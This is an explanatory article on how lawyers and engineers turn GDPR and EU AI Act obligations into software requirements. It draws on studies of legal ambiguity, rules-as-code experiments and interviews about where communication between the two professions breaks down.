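# How lawyers and engineers work together on software and AI compliance, and where communication between them breaks down

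## What do lawyers and engineers each contribute when a law applies to software?

Software compliance means making a computer system do what the law requires and being able to show afterwards that it does. This takes both legal and technical knowledge, which one person rarely has. Legal experts (in-house counsel, outside lawyers, data protection officers, privacy specialists) know what a law requires in a given case. Engineers, who design, build, train and test the system, know what it does with data, what it could do instead, and what trade-offs that would involve. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act in particular force these professions to work together. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to organisations that handle personal data. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

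### From legal text to evidence

Tracing one obligation in detail is the easiest way to see what lawyers and engineers each need to know. *Legal Requirements Analysis* (Abualhaija, Ceci and Briand, 2023) uses Article 33 of the GDPR, on personal data breaches. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must notify the national data protection regulator of a breach without "undue delay", and if possible within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it. The controller need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A late notice must include reasons for the delay.

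Legal theorists distinguish the words of such a provision from the norm, the rule that a reader takes the words to express. Abualhaija and colleagues find two norms here: a duty to notify within 72 hours any breach likely to create a risk for people, and a duty to attach reasons to a late notice. The legal expert gets from the words to the norm through legal interpretation, which means deciding what the text means for a particular case. For example, the expert decides whether a company becomes "aware" of a breach at the automated alert or only once a person has checked and confirmed it. The expert also interprets "undue delay", an open-textured term, meaning one that the legislators left imprecise on purpose. To judge whether a breach is unlikely to harm anyone, the legal expert needs the engineer, who knows which database leaked and whether the company had encrypted it.

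Next comes the requirement, a statement of what a system must do or be, precise enough to build and test. Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that finds such statements, writes them down and maintains them. The chapter offers three examples for Article 33:

- On detection of a data breach on the system's server, a notification service must start.
- The service must email the chief information officer within 72 hours of the breach's occurrence.
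- When the recipient opens the email, the server must store a read receipt.

An engineer could build all three without asking any questions, but they differ considerably from the article. The law requires notice to the regulator, but the email goes to an officer of the company. The system counts 72 hours from the moment the breach occurs, while the legal deadline runs from the moment the controller becomes aware of it. If an intruder goes unnoticed for two months, the system has failed its own requirement before anyone could act, yet the company still has its full 72 hours in law. The three statements also omit the reasons for delay and the exception for harmless breaches. These differences may be deliberate, since an internal alert is a sensible first step and a lawyer and an engineer may have agreed that a person will handle the rest. Only someone who understands both the article and the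 requirements can tell whether they are.

A developer then writes the notification service, which takes nearly all engineering knowledge, such as which servers keep logs, what kind of event the software can detect, and what happens if the mail server is down as well. A service that watches one server will not react to a stolen laptop, though a lawyer who reads "data breach" might well assume it does. A tester simulates a breach and checks that the email leaves in time. This step is called verification, which means checking that what the team built meets the stated requirement. The service can pass even if the email goes to the wrong recipient, because the tester compares the code with the requirement and not with the article.

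Finally, Article 33 requires the controller to document every breach, its effects and the remedy, so that the regulator can check compliance. Engineers produce the evidence, such as logs, timestamps and the read receipt, and legal experts judge what a regulator will want to see. *A Rapid Review Regarding the Concept of Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering* (Ruohonen, 2025) points out that regulators and ultimately the courts, rather than either profession, decide whether all this satisfies the law.

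People pass knowledge along this path in artefacts, which are documents, models, templates or tickets that record it. A boundary object is an artefact that both professions can use although each reads it in its own way. A data-flow diagram can be one if the engineer sees systems and interfaces in it and the lawyer sees disclosures to third parties. Traceability means recorded links from a legal provision to its interpretation, then to the requirement, and then to the code, tests and evidence. These links let a developer who wants to change the notification service see that it exists because of Article 33, and they let a lawyer who hears of an amendment find the code it affects.

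Writers on the subject tend to be too certain about how closely real projects follow this division of knowledge. Ruohonen reviewed 21 open-access papers that define or characterise legal requirements. Several assert that engineers lack legal knowledge, or that they implement legal requirements late and reluctantly, but none of these supports the assertion with robust empirical evidence. The sample is small and excludes paywalled papers, so better evidence may exist.

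### What the GDPR requires them to do together

Lawyers and engineers need each other to satisfy three provisions of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016).

Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design, which means that the controller must put safeguards in place both when it decides how to process data and during the processing itself. It also requires data protection by default, which means that the system processes only the personal data each purpose needs unless the user changes a setting. When choosing safeguards, the controller must consider the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the risks to people's rights. An engineer can advise on the state of the art and the cost, and a legal expert can advise on the rights at stake. Somebody has to weigh these against each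 other, preferably early, because it is far easier to plan a database around coded identifiers than to remove the names from one already in use. *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a legal analysis published before the GDPR took effect, called Article 25 a qualified duty and predicted that the article's flaws would limit its influence on how people develop information systems.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures against them. Necessity and proportionality are legal tests, but the description has to come from people who know the system. If they get it wrong, the legal analysis will not match the system the company runs.

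The controller must also seek advice on the assessment from its data protection officer (DPO), if it has one. The DPO is an independent adviser and monitor whom many organisations must appoint under the GDPR. Under Article 38(1), the organisation must involve the DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in all issues that relate to the protection of personal data. A company that tells its DPO about a new feature on the day of release has hardly met this requirement. According to the practitioner's guide *Tasks of the Data Protection Officer*, the DPO advises on the impact assessment and monitors how it is carried out but does not lead it.

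### What the AI Act requires them to do together

The AI Act resembles product-safety law more than the GDPR does. Its duties depend on what a system is for and on a company's role in supplying or using it. Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for purposes that aren't private. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and the employer who buys it is a deployer.

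The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I and needs third-party assessment, such as a medical device. Most AI systems fall into neither group, and the European Commission cites an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85% would face no requirements under the Act.

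A system's classification depends largely on its intended purpose, and under Article 3 the evidence for that purpose includes the provider's instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. An engineer who adds a line to the documentation about a further use for the tool may therefore change its legal category without any lawyer knowing.

Articles 9 to 15 set out what a high-risk system must have:

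- risk management (Article 9)
- suitable data and data governance (Article 10)
- technical documentation (Article 11)
- automatic logs (Article 12)
- information for deployers (Article 13)
- human oversight (Article 14)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

*Article 17*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, also requires a quality management system, set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. Its contents include a strategy for regulatory compliance, which a legal department might draft, and procedures for design verification and for testing before, during and after development, which would need engineers. A provider that does not fully apply the relevant harmonised standards (European technical standards that the Commission has requested in support of the law) must document how else it will meet the requirements. Engineers would normally look to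 such standards for a technical reading of the law, so without them the provider has to work one out itself. A European standard for Article 17, EN 18286, now exists, and BSI, the British standards body, describes it as particularly relevant to providers of high-risk systems.

The technical documentation requires both legal and engineering knowledge. Under *Annex IV*, also in the European Commission's text, it must include the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the provenance of the training data, an assessment of the human oversight measures, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons. It must also cover any trade-off in the technical solutions that the provider adopted to comply. If a team accepted a less accurate model because human overseers could interpret its output more easily, the engineers could describe that decision. To record it as a trade-off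 between legal requirements, they would also need to know that Articles 14 and 15 apply to it.

As of December 2026 none of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its recitals give as reasons the late arrival of standards and guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, likewise found that several member states had yet to appoint theirs. The main dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* are now these:

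| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement begins for the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
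| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in products under Annex I |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for its type take effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Engineers will make the design changes, and someone with legal knowledge will have to judge which are significant.

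The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, to their best extent, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, and EU legislators added that nobody has to guarantee a specific level in any individual. The Act's definition of AI literacy covers legal rights and obligations as well as the technology's opportunities and risks, so the original requirement was about the closest thing in the Act to a duty to teach lawyers and engineers something about each other's subject.

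### Who does the work

In-house counsel are lawyers employed by the company. They interpret the law for it and look after its interests, and they usually handle contracts, disputes and other legal work too. The data protection officer (DPO) has a more protected position, because the organisation may not instruct the DPO on how to carry out the role and must provide the necessary resources and access to its processing operations. The DPO may be an employee or an outside contractor. In a 2024 report, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) cited 2023 research that put the number of organisations in the European Economic Area with a registered DPO at more than 700,000. That figure does not measure how much attention each organisation gets. The EDPB recommended that companies with an external DPO check how many other clients the DPO serves, and it also listed insufficient expert knowledge as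 a problem.

On the engineering side, developers write and change the code. The product owner decides what a development team builds and in what order, including when it implements a legal requirement. Product owners and team leads often pass requirements and questions between legal experts and engineers, who may never meet each other.

The AI governance officer is a newer role that varies by company, but it typically involves some mix of keeping an inventory of AI systems, classifying them and getting colleagues to supply documentation. The AI Act does not require anyone to appoint one, as the European Commission confirms in its answers to companies. Article 17 requires only an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. The post may go to a lawyer, a data scientist or the DPO. If the DPO takes it on, the company must make sure that the new tasks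 do not conflict with the DPO's independence.

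## Why can a legal text not be handed to engineers as a specification?

Engineers build from a specification, the full set of requirements for a system. Legislators expect officials, lawyers and eventually judges to apply a law to situations nobody has thought of yet, so they use terms that leave room for interpretation and often spread one rule over several texts. An engineer who works from the legal text alone has to fill in whatever is missing, and may not notice the gaps.

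### How long is "undue delay"?

Article 12(3) of the GDPR, which applies when people ask an organisation for their data or exercise another of their rights, uses the same phrase as Article 33. The organisation must respond "without undue delay" and in any event within one month. It can take up to two more months if the complexity and number of the requests make that necessary.

The GDPR requires a company to answer a person's request for their data "without undue delay", but a developer cannot program a timer from that phrase because it doesn't specify a length of time. *Beyond silos* (Siclari, Lannier and colleagues, 2025) describes how legal scholars and software engineers in Luxembourg split the phrase into two requirements for RegCheck, a research project on whether financial apps comply with the GDPR. First, the system confirms that it has received the request and tells the person that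 the period for an answer has begun. Then, within one month, it must send the data, explain the delay, or give reasons for refusing and tell the person how to complain to a regulator or go to court.

A developer can build this and a tester can test it, but it is not equivalent to Article 12(3). The article sets one month as the outer limit and separately requires an answer "without undue delay", which may mean answering earlier. Suppose a bank's database can produce the file in a minute, but the bank always waits until the last permitted day to send it. The system would pass every test, and a regulator could still find the delay undue. The number in the code is therefore a legal interpretation, which somebody has to derive from regulators' guidance and court decisions and revise when those change.

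Even a phrase as simple as "one month" needs a lawyer's interpretation. Siclari and colleagues treat it as 30 days. But under the EU's general rules on time limits, the response to a request that arrives on 31 January is normally due on the last day of February, while a 30-day timer would run into March.

### "Necessary", "provided" and "a copy"

The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR allows an organisation to process only the personal data necessary for its purpose, but sets no outer limit on how much that is. Siclari and colleagues give the example of banking software that asks for a customer's age or marital status. Whether those data are necessary may depend on which other legislation applies. If a statute requires the bank to check that a borrower is an adult, the date-of-birth field is necessary. If the same developers copy the form into a budgeting app that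 no such statute covers, the field may be unlawful, even though the code is the same. Engineers also have a reason to interpret "necessary" broadly, because more data can make a product work better.

The RegCheck team found it easier to derive requirements from the rights the GDPR gives people, such as access to their data, than from its principles, such as data minimisation. But the articles that set out these rights contain ordinary words with legal meanings. Article 20 entitles people to receive, in a machine-readable format, the data they have "provided" to a company. Most developers would probably take that to mean whatever the user typed into a form. According to the EU regulators' guidance, it also covers data the company gathered by observing the user, such as search history, transaction records and access logs. Article 15(3) entitles people to "a copy" of their data, and the EU Court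 of Justice decided in 2023 that the copy must faithfully reproduce all the personal data the organisation is processing.

An engineer could study both articles carefully and still build the wrong thing, because part of each rule lies outside the article. The outside sources also differ in legal force. A judgment of the Court of Justice binds everyone, while regulators' guidelines mix explanations of the law with advice on good practice, such as making the option to request access clear and visible. The RegCheck team had to label the requirements that came from such advice, because an engineer cannot tell from the wording alone which requirements are compulsory.

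### Two meanings of "incomplete"

When lawyers and engineers complain that requirements are incomplete, they mean different things, as Siclari and colleagues explain. To an engineer, a requirement is internally incomplete if it lacks a value, such as the number of days that "undue delay" allows. A set of requirements is externally incomplete if it omits something the system needs, such as a duty to tell people when to expect an answer. To a lawyer, a requirement is incomplete until someone has specified the context in which it will apply, especially the country and its legal framework.

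An engineer could start work on the requirement "Within one month of a request, the system shall send the customer a copy of all personal data about that customer," because it gives a trigger, a deadline and an output. A lawyer would ask who will run the system and where. If a bank runs it and has reported the customer to the authorities over a suspicious transaction, sending all the data would tip off the customer. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, denies customers any explanation of such reports, because a warning would give a money launderer time to move the funds. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU and national legislators restrict people's rights for purposes of this kind, and national laws differ. Belgium's anti-money-laundering law excludes those rights altogether for data that a firm processes under it.

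Conversely, a requirement can satisfy lawyers but be incomplete for engineers. Many lawyers would accept "A Belgian bank shall answer access requests without undue delay, except for data it processes under the anti-money-laundering law", because it settles the country, the business and the exception. The engineer still needs a specific time limit and a way for the software to recognise which records fall under the exception. In a review meeting, the lawyer and the engineer could each declare a different version complete and be right by the standards of their own profession.

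### When are data anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so its scope depends on what "anonymous" means. Engineers often call a dataset anonymous once they have deleted the names or replaced them with codes. The GDPR's term for replacing names with codes is pseudonymisation, and the data remain personal data for whoever keeps the key that links the codes to the names.

Computer scientists also have stricter definitions. A table is *k*-anonymous, for instance, if every combination of potentially identifying attributes in it, such as postcode, year of birth and sex, appears in at least *k* rows. With *k* = 5, someone who knows those three facts about a neighbour can narrow the search to no fewer than five rows. A tester can check this by counting. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, the legal question is whether anyone has means of identifying the person that they are reasonably likely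 to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Counting rows does not settle this, because the answer depends on what other information people can get from outside the table.

In September 2025, the Court of Justice clarified in *EDPS v SRB* how far the definition of personal data depends on who holds the data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data. The Court held that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people.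 But the SRB could identify the people who commented, and the Court held that its duty to inform them depended on its own position when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify them. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

Engineers normally treat sensitivity as a property of the data, and many systems label each database column as personal or not. But after *EDPS v SRB*, the same file can be personal data on one company's server and anonymous on another's. The correct label can also change while the file stays the same, for example if the recipient buys a second dataset that makes people identifiable. If a lawyer approves a transfer because the data are "anonymous for the recipient", engineers could easily misunderstand this to mean that their own company can stop treating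 the data as personal.

### One speed limit and 52 programs

Data protection law is unusually abstract, but programmers can also implement a speed limit very differently, even though it seems to require only comparing two numbers. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write a program that compared a car's recorded speeds on an hour-long commute with the speed limits and issued mock tickets. For the same drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog.

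The programmers could end up so far apart without misreading the limit because they had to settle questions that a police officer with a speed gun rarely faces. If a car stays above the limit for five minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second, a programmer has to decide whether the driver has committed one offence or 300. On hilly roads, the car sometimes exceeded the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it, and the programmers had to decide whether that deserved a ticket. They also had to choose between the letter of the law and its intent, which might allow for minor excesses, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports.

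Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the researchers gave some programmers an extra written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. The researchers recommended that legislators or law enforcement agencies draft such specifications and rigorously test the resulting programs. The programmers were students at the US Military Academy at West Point. Experienced developers might have differed less, but they would have had to make the same choices without guidance from the speed limit.

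### Can engineers spot the places that need a lawyer?

If engineers could recognise where a text needs a legal decision, they could send those passages to a lawyer and work on the rest. Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, tested this ability in 17 students in a graduate privacy course in the United States. Nine described themselves as technologists, and the other eight were more interested in business or legal compliance. They had 50 minutes to mark ambiguities in 104 lines of a federal regulation on electronic health records, using a list of six types of ambiguity. On average they found 33.47 ambiguities, or about one for every three lines. Vagueness was the most common type. In another case, the duty to let users "electronically record, modify, and retrieve" a patient's vital signs could be read as requiring software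 that can change the patient's pulse.

The students agreed very little on whether engineers should be able to build software that complies with each of the 23 paragraphs. Massey and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and got 0.0052. If a company relied on such judgments to decide which paragraphs go to the legal department, the outcome would depend mostly on who read them. In nearly half of the cases where students thought engineers could comply with a paragraph, they had also marked an ambiguity in it as unintended.

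People's backgrounds influenced which problems they noticed. Technologists found 1.8 times as many passages with missing detail as the policy group, while the policy group found 4.4 times as many words with more than one meaning. This difference fits the two senses of "incomplete" above and suggests that a company would catch more problems if people from both professions read the same text.

The study has no correct list of ambiguities to compare answers with, so it measures agreement rather than accuracy. Earlier research by members of the same group compared the judgments of graduate-level software engineering students with the consensus of experts on US health privacy law. The students could not reliably judge whether a requirement met its legal obligations. Individuals tended to accept requirements that needed more work, and groups tended to reject requirements that already complied.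 The individuals' mistakes would probably worry a company more, because nobody has a reason to recheck a requirement that an engineer has approved.

### What happens when lawyers write the code?

Perhaps people with legal training should do the translating themselves. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants translate parts of Australia's Copyright Act into Turnip, a programming language for legal rules. In Turnip, a coder first defines "atoms", most of which are true-or-false statements, and then connects them in if-then rules. A rule can make its conclusion obligatory, permitted or prohibited, and an exception can override the rule.

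In the first week, each assistant worked alone on four "fair dealing" exceptions, which let people use a protected work for purposes such as research, criticism, satire or news reporting. At the start of the second week, the three assistants spent two hours agreeing on key atoms, then separately coded three other sections of the Act. Witt and colleagues measured the similarity between two coders' files by dividing the number of shared items by the average number of items per file. They measured it again after tidying the code by standardising names and tenses, dropping words such as "the", and repairing rules that would not run.

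| Average similarity between coders | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, after agreeing on key atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

These figures exaggerate the legal disagreement, because a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, and the files look different even though the computer reaches the same conclusion. The improvement between the weeks is also hard to interpret. There were only three assistants, and they coded different sections each week, so the second week's sections may have been easier to code consistently. Agreement among the assistants also doesn't show that their coding was correct.

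Some differences did matter legally. The Act allows fair dealing for "research or study". One assistant coded this as a single atom, while another split it into eight that kept research and study separate. An Australian court has considered the two separately, so the single atom risks losing that distinction. Another provision lists matters that "shall" count in deciding whether a dealing is fair. Two assistants coded these as obligations and one coded them as plain facts. Checking that the code is valid Turnip would not catch this difference, because both versions are valid.

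The assistants also met questions that they could not settle by reading more law. Whether a news report gives "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work depends on the report, so they marked such terms with an asterisk to call for human judgment. They could not have asked a court either, because under the Australian constitution courts decide actual disputes and do not give advice in advance. Legal training helps coders recognize unsettled questions, but it does not give them the authority to settle them.

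### What happens when a legal expert joins the programmer?

The usual advice is to put a lawyer on the development team. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) compared nine teams of one or two computer scientists with six teams that paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. The 25 participants were computing students or recent graduates with industry experience, and law students who had worked in legal practice. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that uses people's answers about their debts to predict whether an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code applies to them.

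The excerpt lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, domestic support such as child maintenance, and certain educational debts unless repayment would cause "undue hardship". Escher and colleagues chose it because lawyers regard it as clear that each debt needs separate treatment, but know that what counts as undue hardship is open. Separate treatment means that a person who owes child support may still get relief from a student loan.

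Only two of the 15 tools got the clear part right, one from each kind of team. Some computer scientists concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One of them said this "doesn't seem right", but they trusted their reading of the words over their common sense. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy.

On the mixed teams, the legal experts made no mistakes when they discussed the law directly. The errors arose as the law was turned into code. After spoken explanations had failed, five of the six experts wrote an outline or other plan for their partner. These plans were often vague about what should happen after a particular answer. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud, so the tool never asked those users about student loans. The programmers nevertheless treated the plans as final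 and resisted spoken corrections. In half of the mixed teams, the legal expert took no part in testing, which might have revealed the mistakes.

"Undue hardship" went wrong in a different way. Most US courts apply a strict test, under which debtors must show that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Others use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. The teams handled the phrase as follows:

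| What the tool did with "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 tools) | With a legal expert (6 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the phrase and left users to interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Ignored the exception | 1 | 0 |
| Applied a stricter version of the courts' tests | 0 | 5 |
| Sent users to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

All six legal experts recognised that the phrase was legally ambiguous, but none of the teams of computer scientists did. Five of the experts then made it harsher than the law because they believed a computer needs sharp boundaries. Many of them replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. So the legal experts' ideas about software distorted the law, much as the programmers' ideas about law had. A programmer could have told them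 that a tool can return "a court might go either way" as easily as "yes" or "no".

Hardly anyone noticed the errors. When Escher and colleagues asked whether court clerks could use the tool to decide real cases, 15 of the 19 computer scientists agreed and none of the six legal experts did. Four of the legal experts would, however, have let the tool advise the public.

The experiment is too small to show that legal experts make no difference, since only one tool in six was correct against one in nine. It does show that adding an expert is not enough. The mixed team that succeeded did much more than divide the work. Its legal expert read court decisions aloud and asked what each program file did, the computer scientist asked questions about the law, and the final plan used structured if-else statements that left little to guess. Students who meet for one afternoon are also a poor model of a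 large company with project managers and months to test. Escher and colleagues consider their set-up closer to non-profit projects and legal hackathons.

### Should legislators write the law as code?

One proposed solution is for legislators to write rules in formal logic, so that engineers would have nothing left to interpret. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) argues for this, saying that developers could work from logical and mathematical specifications and the software industry would not have to interpret the law. The "rules as code" movement covers both coding existing laws and drafting new laws in words and code together. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI agents check coded law each time they act, so that a change in the law would also change their conduct.

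A legal text works best as a specification where legislators have already made the choices that a program needs. The legal scholar Harry Surden argues, as Escher and colleagues summarise him, that software suits areas of law with predictable outcomes, such as personal income tax, where officials have little leeway. Siclari and colleagues add some sentencing frameworks. Commercial software has applied tax rules for decades. OpenFisca, a platform that began in the French government, calculates both taxes and benefits from coded rules, and researchers designed the programming language Catala for the same kind of law. Even tax software involves more judgment than it appears to. Robohub reports that Surden, at the conference where Shay's team presented the speeding experiment, pointed out that the US tax authority accepts the design decisions in the tax program TurboTax more or less without question.

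Benefits rules also consist largely of thresholds and formulas, but they have produced some of the worst failures. Australia's "robodebt" system compared welfare payments with tax office income data and demanded repayment from people it identified as overpaid. It spread annual income evenly over the year, although entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight. The arithmetic was correct, but the method had no basis in law. The government raised hundreds of thousands of erroneous debts, and Witt and colleagues put the value of the resulting class action settlement at more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. In Colorado, a benefits system asked applicants for food assistance whether they were beggars, a term that appears in no relevant legal text. Numerical rules are little help unless someone with legal authority checks how the program uses the numbers.

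Elsewhere, legislators often have good reasons to leave a term open. A law that requires "reasonable" encryption, in an example from Massey and colleagues, can outlive any particular algorithm, whereas a law that names the algorithm may be out of date within a few years. Courts can also apply a general term to facts that nobody foresaw. In the EU, an open term gives member states some discretion, which Siclari and colleagues consider indispensable where fundamental rights are at stake. More precise drafting would remove that discretion and would not necessarily help engineers much. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) finds that the road rules that are easiest to formalise are not enough to make an automated car comply with the rules for human drivers.

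Defenders of vague law tend to overlook that the software will contain a number even if legislators did not choose one. A company will then choose it, possibly in a way that suits the company. Articles 12(3) and 33 of the GDPR offer a reasonable compromise, since each sets a fixed period and a looser duty to act sooner where possible. An engineer can code the fixed period more or less directly, and the legal expert can concentrate on the looser duty. Legislators could combine the two more often without turning the law into a program.

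Even perfectly clear rules can be hard to turn into code. Shay's team asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that legislators write many laws on the unspoken assumption that enforcement will be patchy and sometimes lenient. They recommend that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement preserve human judgment at another. *Inside Baseball* (2026) finds a similar gap, a deliberate one, between a clear rule and the automated system that calls balls and strikes. Human discretion also lets in bias and error, and a coded rule at least treats everyone alike. But a developer who codes a speed limit to the letter makes the law stricter than it was in practice,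 and should get that decision from someone with the authority to make it.

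## Where does communication between lawyers and developers break down?

To get a legal decision, a developer has to notice the need for one, find someone to ask and understand the answer. To study how this works inside companies, Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues (2024), in *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that*, interviewed ten developers, ten privacy experts and ten "team coordinators", such as product owners and project managers, who act as go-betweens. They invited the coordinators only after the first ten interviews, because developers and experts kept mentioning them. Half of the privacy experts had legal job titles, such as barrister or legal adviser, and most of the others were DPOs or managers who also dealt with security.

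All 30 participants were recruited in autumn 2022 through Upwork, a freelancing website. They worked in 16 countries under different privacy laws. Although 18 had full-time jobs, some participants had worked with companies only as outside consultants or temporary developers. The freelancers and part-timers complained more about missing information and context, so the sample may make communication look worse than it is among permanent colleagues. On the other hand, 15 of the 31 invited developers declined or did not reply, compared with 2 of the 12 privacy experts. The developers who agreed to spend an hour talking about privacy probably cared about it more than most developers do.

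The numbers below count the people who mentioned a problem in an interview. If six of ten developers mentioned one, the other four did not necessarily disagree. They may not have thought of it at the time.

### How do requirements reach developers?

Participants described three patterns of communication, which companies sometimes mixed:

| Pattern | How the requirements travel | What happens to a developer's question |
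|---|---|---|
| One-way | The expert writes them and hands them over once | The development team has to answer it alone |
| Artefact only | Both sides work on a shared document | The developer writes a comment or opens a ticket, and the expert replies in writing |
| Interactive | Experts and developers discuss the project directly | The developer asks the expert |

The one-way pattern was the most common, although Horstmann and colleagues do not say how many participants described each pattern. It was typical of companies that hired an outside expert just to write the requirements. By the time a developer had a question, the expert was no longer available. Cost was part of the reason. One legal adviser said clients with limited budgets found long discussions with privacy professionals too expensive.

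A shared document gives developers a place to ask questions and keeps a record of the answers, but they still have to realise that something is missing. In the bankruptcy experiment by Escher and colleagues, programmers treated their legal partners' vague written plans as final, so a comment box would not have helped them much.

Even where an expert was available, developers seldom spoke to one directly. Of the 20 developers and experts, 19 said that they often dealt with the other profession through someone in a leadership position, such as the owner of a small company. All ten coordinators passed requirements from privacy experts to developers, but their own background was in software rather than law, so legal questions often went through another layperson.

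A good go-between clarifies legal questions as well as forwarding documents. One product owner described legal questions of about ten words that had to be split into five or six simpler ones before anyone could answer them. The product owner usually had to speak to the legal side in person to find out what the questions meant. Four developers without such help said that they were rarely involved in discussions about privacy and wanted someone to contact. One added that a busy contact may just hand over a whole file of client information, which the developer perhaps should not see.

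*Understanding the Implementation of Technical Measures* (Klymenko, Elahidoost and colleagues, 2022) found similar distance in interviews with 16 privacy professionals in legal and technical jobs. Apart from the data protection officer, legal staff very rarely dealt with engineers below management level. They talked more often to technical leaders, such as the head of information security. One privacy engineer took legal questions first to senior colleagues who used to be lawyers. Large firms can afford to employ former lawyers, but most development teams don't have one to ask.

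### When does the legal expert get involved?

Nine of the ten privacy experts told Horstmann and colleagues that they usually joined a project at the beginning. But five had joined some projects only on request, and four had joined some after the product was in use. Three developers said privacy work usually started in the testing phase. Both accounts could be true, because an expert can advise a product owner from the first day without any developer hearing about it.

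When advice comes late, developers may have to redesign software or find that they cannot use it. One developer described having to redesign code because a privacy requirement affected so many components. An expert interviewee recalled developers who had a marketing tool for recordings largely in place when they asked for advice, and were told they could not use it.

Timing probably also affects how developers see legal experts. At the design stage, an expert can suggest a different way to achieve the same goal. During testing, the expert can often do little except approve or object, and a developer who deals with legal experts only at that stage will mostly hear objections.

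### Whose access, and to what?

Horstmann and colleagues also gave participants short requirements from an imaginary legal department and asked them to explain aloud what they would do. A company that employs both professions had confirmed that the examples were realistic. One read, "The access control must be enabled for the following table: Table_1b".

Access control means restricting who can see or change data, and any database can do it. But the instruction does not specify who should have access, whether they may only read the data or also change it, or whether the restriction covers the whole table. Six of the ten coordinators could not tell what they were supposed to implement, and seven of the ten developers wanted a clearer definition.

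Suppose the table belongs to a clinic and contains names, appointments and diagnoses. A developer could require a password and let all staff read everything. Access control would be on, and a tester could confirm that outsiders cannot get in. But the receptionist, who needs only names and appointments, could still read every diagnosis. The developer knows how to hide a column, and the legal expert can judge whether a receptionist needs to see it, but the requirement doesn't mention columns or receptionists.

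"Access control" is an engineering term, not the legal jargon that people often blame for failures like this. It may have seemed precise to a legal expert because it comes from engineering. The requirement doesn't say who needs which data and why, which is the part that needs legal knowledge.

Six privacy experts acknowledged that developers struggle with legal texts, and three developers said so themselves. The paper's title comes from a remark one of these developers made about HIPAA, the US law on health data. But five developers complained that requirements lacked context or clear tasks. Rewriting the text in plain English would not solve that problem, because an instruction like "Turn on access control for Table_1b" is already plain but just as incomplete.

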